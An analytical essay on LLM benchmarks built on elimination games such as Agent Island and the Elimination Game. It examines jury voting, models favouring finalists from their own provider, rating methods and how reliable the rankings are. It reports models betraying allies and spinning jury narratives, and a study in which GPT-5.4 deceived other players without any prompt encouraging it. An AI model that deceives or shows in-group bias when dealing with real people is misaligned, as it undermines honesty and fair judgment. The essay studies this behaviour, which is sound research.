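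But you promised Nora a place in the final, and two of the four current jurors are her friends. If you vote her out, she and both friends vote for Omar, and you lose even if the other two jurors choose you. If you keep her, her friends vote for her, and you need votes from Omar and both other jurors. The chance of that is 0.5³, or 12.5%.

Removing the strongest rival is a mistake here only because revenge is certain. If all three take revenge with probability g and otherwise vote impartially, removing Nora gives you a 0.99(1 − g) chance of winning, which is better than 12.5% unless g is above about 87%. A player should therefore worry about a rival's friends on the jury, but a vague fear of resentment is not a good reason to keep a strong opponent.

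In Agent Island and the Elimination Game, everyone who misses the final becomes a juror, so voting out an enemy early doesn't keep that enemy off the jury. On the television show Survivor it can, because only contestants who leave after the tribes merge join the jury, according to *The Evolution of Survivor Gameplay Norms*. In the simulation by Thudium and colleagues, jurors relied on what they had learned about the finalists before leaving, so the first jurors could judge finalists only by their early behaviour.

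### What a juror might reward

A juror can no longer win, and if there are two finalists and no later vote, it has no reason to vote against its preference. The jury's ballots should therefore be the most sincere in the game. Karlan's paper *Survivor* (2017) suggests that economists may need to count pride and honour among the things people value, and a juror has few other motives left.

Finalists' speeches show what they think jurors want. lechmazur does not label the published quotations by stage, but the wording of these suggests they come from the final.

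| What a juror might reward | An appeal to it | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | "My proactive moves shaped this finale" | DeepSeek R1 |
| Loyalty | "I've earned my place by honoring bonds" | DeepSeek R1 |
| Honesty | P5 "relied heavily on deception and broken promises" | Grok 2 |
| Similarity | "the honorable path we all strove for" | o1 |
| Revenge | "Their relentless aggression directly contributed to many of your eliminations" | QwQ-32B |

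Appeals to integrity are much more common in the published quotations than boasts about strategy. In their explanations, jurors credited all four losing finalists discussed earlier with strategic play but still rejected them, which fits this pattern. These are only four cases, and a juror may find it easier to write that it voted for integrity than that it wanted revenge.

The finalists' speeches are also poor evidence of how anyone played. Before one vote, DeepSeek R1 told an ally that afterwards "we frame jury narrative: our alliance as strategic, loyal". If both finalists claim to be honest, jurors have to compare the claims with what they remember or decide on some other basis.

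According to the voting records that the finalists recited to the jury in the Agent Island game described earlier, XTFR had voted against four of the five jurors and PXBB against three. The risk that these jurors would retaliate does not seem to have deterred either finalist.

| Juror | Votes from XTFR | Votes from PXBB | Further cause for resentment |
|---|---|---|---|
| WGWF | 1 | 0 | – |
| HQKM | 0 | 0 | – |
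| QSZX | 2 | 2 | Believed PXBB had agreed to spare it |
| FDDZ | 1 | 2 | – |
| ZJLW | 1 | 1 | Was XTFR's first ally |

If jurors voted only out of resentment, WGWF and ZJLW would choose PXBB, and QSZX and FDDZ would choose XTFR. HQKM, which neither finalist had voted against, would cast the deciding vote. PXBB won, but the published extracts don't include the jurors' ballots. It may have won with the votes of WGWF, ZJLW and HQKM, or it may have persuaded jurors who had more reason to resent it than XTFR.

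### Provider preference in Agent Island

Murphy tested whether jurors favour finalists from their own provider, the company that makes the model. The analysis uses only games whose two finalists came from different providers. It pairs each juror with each finalist, which gives 3,601 pairs, and estimates the equation

y<sub>ij</sub> = Σ<sub>p</sub> α<sub>p</sub> · 1[provider(j) = p] + β · s<sub>ij</sub> + ε<sub>ij</sub>

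Here y<sub>ij</sub> is 1 if juror i voted for finalist j and 0 otherwise, and s<sub>ij</sub> is 1 if the two share a provider and 0 otherwise. The bracketed term is 1 for the finalist's own provider and 0 for all others, so each provider has its own baseline, α<sub>p</sub>. The last term, ε<sub>ij</sub>, is the part of the vote the equation doesn't explain.

The baselines are needed because some providers' finalists are popular with all jurors. Without them, OpenAI jurors who voted for a strong OpenAI finalist would appear biased even if every other juror had made the same choice. The coefficient β measures the extra support from sharing a provider. Jurors in the same game hear the same speeches, so Murphy clustered the standard errors by game instead of treating every pair as independent.

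Sharing a provider raised the probability of a vote by 8.3 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 4.7 to 11.8. A second equation replaced β with a separate effect for each finalist's provider, grouping providers with fewer than 50 same-provider pairs as "other".

| Finalist's provider | Baseline support (first equation) | Extra support from same-provider jurors | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
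| OpenAI | 61% | +15.7 points | 10.2 to 21.3 |
| Google | 41% | +10.4 points | −3.0 to 23.7 |
| xAI | 41% | +7.5 points | −2.1 to 17.1 |
| Other | 45% | +3.8 points | −6.7 to 14.3 |
| Anthropic | 50% | +3.7 points | −1.7 to 9.1 |

Only OpenAI's effect is statistically clear. Murphy describes the preference as concentrated among OpenAI, Google and xAI finalists, but the intervals for Google and xAI include zero, and Google's is so wide that its true effect could be larger than OpenAI's. The 12-point gap between OpenAI and Anthropic is better supported, at about three times its standard error if the two estimates are independent.

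The pooled effect would rarely decide a game by itself. Suppose five jurors are each equally likely to choose either finalist. If one juror becomes 8.3 points more likely to vote for one finalist, that finalist's chance of winning rises from 50% to about 53%. With the 15.7-point effect for OpenAI, it rises to about 56%. Several jurors from the same provider would have a larger effect.

The 8.3 points probably also overstate how far a juror departs from neutrality, because the comparison group includes jurors from the other finalist's provider. For example, if two finalists are equally good, neutral jurors would support each of them half the time. If jurors have a 7-point preference for their own provider's finalist, they would support it 57% of the time, and jurors from the rival's provider would support it 43% of the time. If the rival's jurors make up a fifth of the comparison group and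 the rest are neutral, the group's average support is 48.6%, and the measured effect is 8.4 points rather than 7.

### How jurors could favour models they cannot identify

A juror might recognise a related model's writing and favour it. *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations* reports that language models prefer their own texts when judging, and links this bias to recognising them. But each model appears only once in a game of Agent Island, so a juror never judges its own writing. For the same bias to help GPT-5.5 win GPT-5.2's vote, GPT-5.2 would have to recognise something their writing has in common.

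A juror may not need to recognize a related model to favor it. A discussion of the same finding points out that two copies of one model tend to answer a question the same way, so each is likely to mark the other's answer as correct. Two models from one company could similarly share ideas about what makes a good argument. If a company trained its models to value explicit rules, a juror from that company might admire a finalist who promised to follow one.

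The preference could also have begun before the final. Models with similar habits may form alliances more easily, and a juror may then vote for a former ally. Murphy's equation does not include promises or earlier votes, so it cannot distinguish loyalty to an ally from liking its speech. But in the cooperative game Exclusion, models did not group by family when labels were hidden, which is some evidence against this explanation.

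Juror ability, which the equation leaves out, could also explain the result for OpenAI. If stronger jurors are better at recognising the stronger finalist, and OpenAI's models are strong in both roles, OpenAI jurors would often choose OpenAI finalists on merit. The baselines do not remove this effect, because they measure how popular a provider's finalists are on average, not how different jurors judge them. Murphy's logs could be used to check whether strong Anthropic jurors supported OpenAI finalists as often as OpenAI jurors did. If so, ability would be the better explanation.

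To test whether style explains the preference, a researcher could have a model from a third company rewrite both final speeches in the same plain style, then ask the jurors to vote again. If the preference disappeared, the jurors had been responding to wording. If it remained, the researcher could remove private conversations from the jurors' memories to see whether old alliances were responsible. Murphy already treats the preference as a problem for the skill ratings, which assume that a model's skill does not depend on who else is playing.

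### Win rates in the final and the cost of betrayal

lechmazur publishes the share of finals that each model won in the Elimination Game, but only as a chart. Readers of an early version put o3-mini at 63% and o1 at slightly more than half. The average over all finals must be 50%, since each has one winner and one loser.

The difference between the two models could be luck. If eliminations were random, o3-mini would reach the final in a quarter of its 394 games, or about 98 times. With that many finals, the 95% interval around 63% would run from about 53% to 72% and overlap with o1's.

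Readers also noticed that Claude models had some of the highest betrayal rates in lechmazur's charts and that GPT-4.5 Preview had one of the lowest. All of these models except Claude 3.5 Haiku finished in the top four of the published ranking. Frequent betrayal, as lechmazur counts it, evidently doesn't prevent a high rank, but the ranking reflects survival as well as success with juries.

Comparing betrayal rates with win rates in the final would not show whether juries punish betrayal, because a more capable model may betray more allies and still persuade more jurors. Other players may also vote out the least skilful traitors before the final.

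A better test would compare jurors within the same final. Suppose one finalist broke a promise to two of the five jurors, and the other broke none. If those two jurors vote against the first finalist more often than the other three, the finalist's general skill cannot explain the difference, because all five are judging the same pair. The test would also need to account for ordinary votes against a juror, to separate anger at a broken promise from anger at being voted out.

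This comparison would miss damage to a finalist's reputation, since jurors may punish a traitor who never betrayed them personally. The researcher could measure that by checking whether jurors with no grievance of their own favour the finalist who broke fewer promises to others. Both tests need evidence that the jurors knew about the betrayal. Agent Island's ballots are secret, but the logs include the final speeches, in which finalists like XTFR and PXBB may reveal how they voted.

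### What human juries reward

Human jurors on Survivor favour men. O'Mara Kunz, Howell and Beasley (2023), in *Surviving Racism and Sexism*, studied 731 contestants in 40 seasons. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Tribe Has Spoken*, they found that women were 63% less likely to win when the other finalist was a man. If this means that a woman's chance of winning was 63% lower than the man's, she would win about 27% of such finals. Race had no significant effect on the jury's choice, and neither race nor gender affected who reached the final after the merge.

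O'Mara Kunz and colleagues suggest that people discriminate more when they can give another reason for their choice, such as keeping the tribe strong. Jurors can give many other reasons, because the show sets no official criteria for a winner. But this doesn't explain why the jury results showed a bias against women and no clear bias by race.

The human equivalent of provider preference, β in Murphy's equation, would be a tendency of women to vote for women and men for men. Measuring it requires data on each juror's vote. The gender result is different because a general preference for men would appear in the equation's baselines, as the popularity of OpenAI finalists does.

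Researchers have also tried to predict winners from votes cast earlier in the season. In *Dynamic Competition Networks*, Bonato, Eikmeier and colleagues (2018) scored each contestant by how often they had voted against the same people as other contestants had. In 35 American seasons, 94% of winners had one of the five highest scores, whereas five contestants chosen at random would include the winner 25% to 31% of the time. In the 82 international seasons covered by *Centrality in dynamic competition networks* (2019), 82% of winners had a top-five score.

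These figures are weak evidence about juries, because contestants who last longer cast more votes and so share more targets, which means almost any finalist will score well. Comparing finalists with one another is more informative, and the tables that Bonato and colleagues published for four seasons make this possible.

| Season | Winner's shared-target score | Other finalists' scores | Votes against the winner | Votes against the other finalists |
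|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borneo | 42 | 34 | 6 | 0 |
| China | 49 | 39, 49 | 5 | 0, 0 |
| Game Changers | 64 | 49, 55 | 3 | 2, 2 |
| Heroes vs Healers vs Hustlers | 41 | 44, 47 | 11 | 7, 2 |

The winner had the highest score outright in only two of the four seasons, and the lowest in one. But in all four, the winner had received more votes than any other finalist, although Bonato and colleagues expected leaders to attract few votes. If votes received were unrelated to winning, the chance of the winner having the most votes in all four seasons would be about 1 in 54.

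One explanation is that other contestants correctly recognised the eventual winner as a threat but failed to remove them. Another is that jurors admire someone who survives repeated attempts to vote them out. Four seasons chosen as illustrations are too few to rely on, and immunity challenges affect the vote counts. Kelly received no elimination votes in Borneo partly because she won immunity near the end. Agent Island has no immunity, and its logs would allow the same comparison across almost a thousand finals.

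## How rules and scoring shape the results

The rules of an elimination game affect which ballot is best, and the scoring affects which model appears to play best. Researchers have measured the effects of removing discussion in such games, showing players which model family the others belong to, and adding advice to the prompt. For most other rules, such as secret ballots and tie-breaks, there are only theoretical arguments.

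### Playing without discussion

In Dead Last, the three finalists each propose a way to split 100 points and score only if their proposals match. They agreed in 40% of 150 games with discussion. When He and colleagues replayed the games with the same models in the same seats but no discussion, agreement fell to 2%, and no model won more than 2% of its games.

This result is more about finals than ballots. Three silent players who all want a fair split can still fail, because 100 doesn't divide evenly by three and they may have to guess who gets the extra point. The replays also had no discussion during the eliminations, so different players may have reached the final. Survivor offers better evidence about ballots, because discussion there led more players to vote for the same target.

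Still, the result shows why an agreeable finalist is worth protecting. If you expect an equal third of the points and a 40% chance of agreement, the final is worth about 13 points to you. With two finalists who would leave you only 20 points but agree 90% of the time, it is worth 18. So your best vote in Dead Last may be against a stubborn player, even if someone else is stronger.

Discussion also makes models easier to tell apart. In Werewolves, removing discussion cut the gap between the highest and lowest ratings from 725 points to 232, although the order of the models stayed nearly the same (a rank correlation of 0.91).

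In one version of the Elimination Game, lechmazur made a smaller change by removing only the private channel. Players can still agree on a target, but they can't recruit votes without warning the target or tell two rivals different stories. A model that ranks lower without private messages probably depends on them, but the published ratings can't show whether its ballots changed or other players trusted it less.

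### Playing with visible model names

Del Giudice and colleagues tested the effect of visible names in Exclusion, their cooperative game. Removing a player takes about two thirds of the votes, and the games with 9 or 12 players fail unless the group shrinks to two or three players within 20 rounds. The table compares games with labels showing each player's model family to games without labels. Tokens are the small units of text that models produce.

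| Players | Rounds used with labels | Tokens produced with labels | Success rate with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 16% more | 37% more | 11% lower |
| 12 | 9% more | 35% more | 39% lower |

These are relative changes. The round counts probably understate the delay, because games without labels already came close to the 20-round limit. With 25 players and 30 rounds, none of the games with labels succeeded, and only 8 of 100 without labels did.

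The number of families may explain why labels did so much more harm with 12 players. With three families of three, a removal takes six votes, so two families can remove a member of the third. With four families of three, a removal takes eight votes, so at least three families have to cooperate. Labels made that harder because models became more inclined to copy a vote if the voter shared their label.

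Agent Island and the Elimination Game would not stall in this way, because somebody leaves every round. Visible model names would be more likely to change who leaves. If players followed votes from their own model family, a member of the largest family would be safest voting against an outsider, however weak or strong. Both games avoid this by hiding the names. SocialGym gives players ordinary first names such as Stephen. These hide the model but suggest a gender, which could affect votes.

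### What the prompt tells players to want

Language models win no money, so their aims in a game depend largely on the prompt. The best vote for a player told to win could therefore differ from the best vote for one told to last as long as possible.

Suppose three players remain in an eight-player game. If you vote against B, you are certain to reach a final against C, where your chance is 0.4. If you attack C instead, you might face B, whom you would beat with probability 0.7, but you run a risk r of being voted out yourself. If only winning counts, you should attack when

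0.7(1 − r) > 0.4,

which is true when r is below 43%. Now suppose that each place you climb is worth one point. Compared with finishing third, reaching the final is worth one point and winning it is worth another, so you should attack when

1.7(1 − r) > 1.4,

which is true only when r is below 18%. A model that spares the strongest player at the last vote may be reasoning badly about how to win, or reasoning well about how to avoid an early exit.

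He and colleagues showed how much prompt text can matter, though in Werewolves rather than an elimination game. GPT-5-mini wrote a strategy guide from the rules alone and revised it twice. The researchers added the guide to one side's prompts and ran 60 games against copies of GPT-5-mini without it. Villagers with the guide won 40% of games, down from 63% without it, and werewolves with the guide won 18%, down from 37%.

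The guide recommended test votes, in which a player votes against someone to see who defends them. Villagers who followed it cast 48% of their votes against a werewolf, down from 68%. Werewolves who followed it called for test votes on the first day in 95% of games, and the villagers responded by casting 82% of their votes against werewolves. A different guide, which GPT-5-mini wrote after reading ten practice games, raised the werewolves' win rate from 37% to 67%. A page or two of advice can therefore make the same model look like a poor or an excellent player.

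Language models can deceive other players even when the prompt doesn't encourage strategy. In *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues placed copies of GPT-5.4 in a resource-gathering simulation, with prompts that did not mention deception or strategy. Players with shared goals deceived others in 29% of their messages, compared with 22% for players with competing goals and 19% when goals were mixed. Competition was evidently not necessary for deception. The comparison varied the players' goals, so it does not show how much more deception a prompt that openly encourages strategy would produce.

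Higher stakes might change behaviour too. A researcher could test this by telling some players that the result has consequences beyond the game and comparing their votes with those of players told it is only a game.

### Other rules that could change the best ballot

Secret ballots should make betrayal safer, since contestants on The Weakest Link often voted against people they had seen vote against them. But if players learn the vote totals, they can more easily work out who cast each vote as the group shrinks. Suppose four players remain, and Ann receives three votes and Ben one. Ann can't vote for herself, so she must have voted against Ben, and everyone else must have voted against her. She now knows that any ally she had in the group betrayed her. A 2–2 tie between Ann and Ben reveals less. They must have voted against each other, but neither can tell which of the other two players also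 voted against them.

Dead Last requires a strict majority to remove a player, which makes an agreement not to vote for one another much more powerful. With six players left, three who make this agreement are safe, because the other three can't reach the four votes they need. Under the plurality rule of the other games, the allies could split their votes and lose a member to the other three. A strict majority also makes it pointless for one player to vote alone against the strongest. If six players voted at random, they would remove someone in only 4% of rounds.

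The Elimination Game can break ties by counting earlier votes, so an unsuccessful vote against a strong rival in the first round can help remove that rival in the fourth. In one message that lechmazur quotes, the reasoning variant of Claude 3.7 Sonnet expressed worry that the votes against it now totalled four, but it described them as a sign that others saw it as a threat and did not mention ties. Agent Island breaks ties at random, so earlier votes don't affect them.

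The number of finalists can determine whether a rival is a threat or an asset. Suppose three of seven jurors like you best. The other four prefer both B and C to you, but two like B best and two like C best. You would lose a two-player final against either B or C by 4–3, but win a three-player final 3–2–2 because B and C would split those four votes. If the game ends with three finalists, you have reason to protect both.

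Memory affects how long a vote can hurt the player who cast it. A juror can punish an early betrayal only if the juror remembers it or a finalist brings it up. The full log of the sample Agent Island game runs to about 221,000 characters, roughly the length of a short novel, so the memory each player writes after every round must leave out a lot. These memories can also preserve mistakes. FDDZ wrongly believed that ZJLW had voted against QSZX, and a player that records such a belief may act on it for the rest of the game. Rerunning the jury vote without these memories would show how much jurors rely on them.

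### Three ways to rate the players

Even with identical rules, the three main benchmarks would rank models differently because they score different parts of the result.

| Benchmark | Rating method | What it takes from each game | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Island | Plackett–Luce | Who won | The order of the six losers |
| Elimination Game | TrueSkill | The order of all eight players | The special value of winning |
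| SocialGym | Elo-style ratings | Who scored higher in each pair | How large the difference was |

In Murphy's Plackett–Luce model, player i's chance of winning is its skill, λ<sub>i</sub>, divided by the total skill at the table. GPT-5.5, with a skill of 5.64, would have a 48% chance (5.64/11.64) against six players with a skill of 1. It won 45% of its games, which fits the formula if its opponents' skill averaged about 1.16.

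Murphy estimates the skills with a Bayesian method, which starts every model at an expected skill of 1 and adjusts it as results come in. The estimate is roughly

λ<sub>i</sub> ≈ (1 + wins) / (1 + S),

where S adds up 1/(total skill at the table) over all the model's games. A loss at a strong table adds less to S and so costs less. With few games, the starting value dominates. GPT-5.4 Pro lost the only game it played, yet it has a skill of 0.89 and ranks 20th of 49, one place above a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that won 28 of 281 games. The 95% interval for GPT-5.4 Pro, from 0.02 to 3.35, shows how little that rank means.

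Seven players can finish in 5,040 different orders, but Agent Island's ratings use only who came first. Murphy acknowledges that ignoring the other places makes it slower to estimate each model's skill. He chose this method to create a winner-takes-all contest, but a rating calculated after the game can't give players that incentive unless they know that only winning counts.

TrueSkill, which Microsoft developed for online games, uses the full finishing order. It represents a model's skill as an average and an uncertainty, and raises the average when the model finishes ahead of players it was not expected to beat. Ratings update after each game, so the order of the games can affect the result, and lechmazur therefore runs TrueSkill several times with the games shuffled. GPT-4.5 Preview leads the Elimination Game with 6.675, but it is effectively tied with the reasoning variant of Claude 3.7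 Sonnet at 6.664, since both ratings have an uncertainty of nearly 0.3.

Winner-only scoring and scoring by finishing order can rank the same models very differently. Suppose that in an eight-player game, one model wins a quarter of the time and is otherwise eliminated first, while another always finishes fourth. The first wins twice as often as an average player, but its average finish is worse than sixth. It therefore ranks far ahead of the second under winner-only scoring and far behind it under scoring by finishing order.

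There is a hint of this in the Elimination Game. Readers of an early version of lechmazur's charts noticed that o3-mini and a DeepSeek model had the most first places, though neither led the ranking. That may be partly because the models played different numbers of games. GPT-4.5 Preview played 306, while o3-mini played 394.

When the other models vote out a strong model early as a threat, its rating falls more under TrueSkill than under Plackett–Luce, which treats every loser in a game alike.

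He and colleagues split each game into pairs of players. In each pair, the player with the higher score wins, and equal scores count as half a win for each. The chance that i beats j depends only on the difference between their ratings, R:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(R<sub>j</sub> − R<sub>i</sub>)/400</sup>).

GPT-5-mini has a rating of 1110 across Survivor and Dead Last, and GPT-4o is second with 1013. This 97-point lead means GPT-5-mini should get a better result than GPT-4o 64% of the time, counting ties as half a win.

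Ties limit how far apart the ratings can be in Dead Last. If the finalists don't agree on a split, presumably all six players score nothing and every pair ties. The finalists agree in 40% of games. In those games, a model that always reached the final and took an equal share would beat the three eliminated players and tie with the other two finalists. In the rest, it would tie with everyone. With a tie counted as half a win, its overall score would be 62%, even though it had never been voted out.

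### How repeatable the rankings are

In replays of SocialGym's Survivor, the winner stayed the same in 27% of 90 pairs of games (95% interval 19% to 37%). If all six players had equal chances, the winner would stay the same 17% of the time.

Results can vary this much even when skill matters. If one player wins 46% of the time and the other five win equally often, two games will have the same winner 27% of the time. A strong favourite can lose more than half its games, so a single game is poor evidence of which model plays best.

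Rankings based on many games are steadier, but still not steady enough for Survivor and Dead Last. He et al. randomly split the games of these two types into halves, ranked the ten models in each half, and compared the rankings. The correlation was 0.55 after correcting for each half having fewer games than the full set, compared with 0.68 to 0.94 for the other groups of games in SocialGym. The corrected figure implies an uncorrected correlation of only about 0.38. By the formula used for the correction, reaching a reliability of 0.9 would take about seven times as many games, or nearly 1,800 instead of 240.

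Much of the instability comes from models that are about equally good. GPT-5-mini is clearly first, but the next six models are within 21 rating points of one another, so the better of any two of them should come out ahead at most 53% of the time. Their order can easily change from one half to the other even if none of them plays differently.

The low reliability also casts doubt on the 0.88 correlation between social-strategy and hidden-role rankings. With reliabilities of 0.55 and 0.94, the correlation should be only about 0.72 even if both rankings reflect the same underlying skills. Either the observed correlation was partly luck or the reliability estimate of 0.55 is too low, and with ten models both are possible.

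In Murphy's larger set of games, GPT-5.5 is clearly ahead of the other models. It has a 99.8% probability of being more skilled than second-place GPT-5.2, while GPT-5.2 has only a 66% probability of being more skilled than third-place GPT-5.3 Codex. The 95% interval for Kimi K2.5, in 23rd place, includes the skill estimates of every model from 16th to 32nd. These figures measure uncertainty from the number of games, assuming the Plackett–Luce formula is correct.

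### How opponents affect a rating

A model can survive because its opponents make mistakes. In SocialGym, the software could not use 0.6% of GPT-5-mini's replies and 11.1% of those from Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest model. One card-trading game caused most of the unusable replies, and without it the rates ranged from 0.05% to 5.9%.

Even the lower figure could affect a close vote. Suppose two opponents plan to vote against you, you and an ally plan to vote against another player, and ties are broken at random. If every vote is valid, you survive half the time. If each opponent has a 5.9% chance of sending an unusable vote and your side makes no errors, you survive about 56% of the time. Opponents' more ordinary mistakes, such as voting against someone who has already left, would help you in the same way.

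He and colleagues also gave one seat at each table to a program that chose at random among its legal moves. In Survivor and Dead Last, the typical model was rated 121 points above this random player, which would still do better than the model about a third of the time, counting ties as half. Even GPT-5-mini, rated 234 points above it, should do better only 79% of the time. A player with no strategy could get this far perhaps because it had no enemies, or because the models did not try hard to remove it.

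A rating may also be valid only against the opponents a model has met. He and colleagues checked this by sorting opponents into stronger, similar and weaker groups. In 21 of 25 comparisons, a model's results were within two percentage points of what its rating predicted. This is reassuring for SocialGym as a whole, but Survivor and Dead Last supplied only 6% of the games behind the main ratings, so the check could easily miss a problem confined to elimination games.

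If players remove threats, a model's strength should help it less when the other players can recognise it, and being second best may be safer than being best. Murphy's formula accounts for neither effect, nor for some jurors' preference for finalists from their own provider. These omissions matter more because he withdrew models that kept losing. Models added later therefore faced stronger opponents, and the ratings correct for that only if the formula is right.

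The change of opponents was more extreme in So Long Sucker, where some games included a person. *SLS-Bench v1* reports that Gemini won 70% of its games against other models but only 3.7% of those with a person, and concludes that Gemini's deception does not work on humans. But people won 88% of the games they played, leaving an average of 4% for each of the three models. Gemini was therefore close to average, while Qwen3 won 9.4%. Gemini lost its advantage over the other models, but its low win rate mostly reflects how much better the people played.
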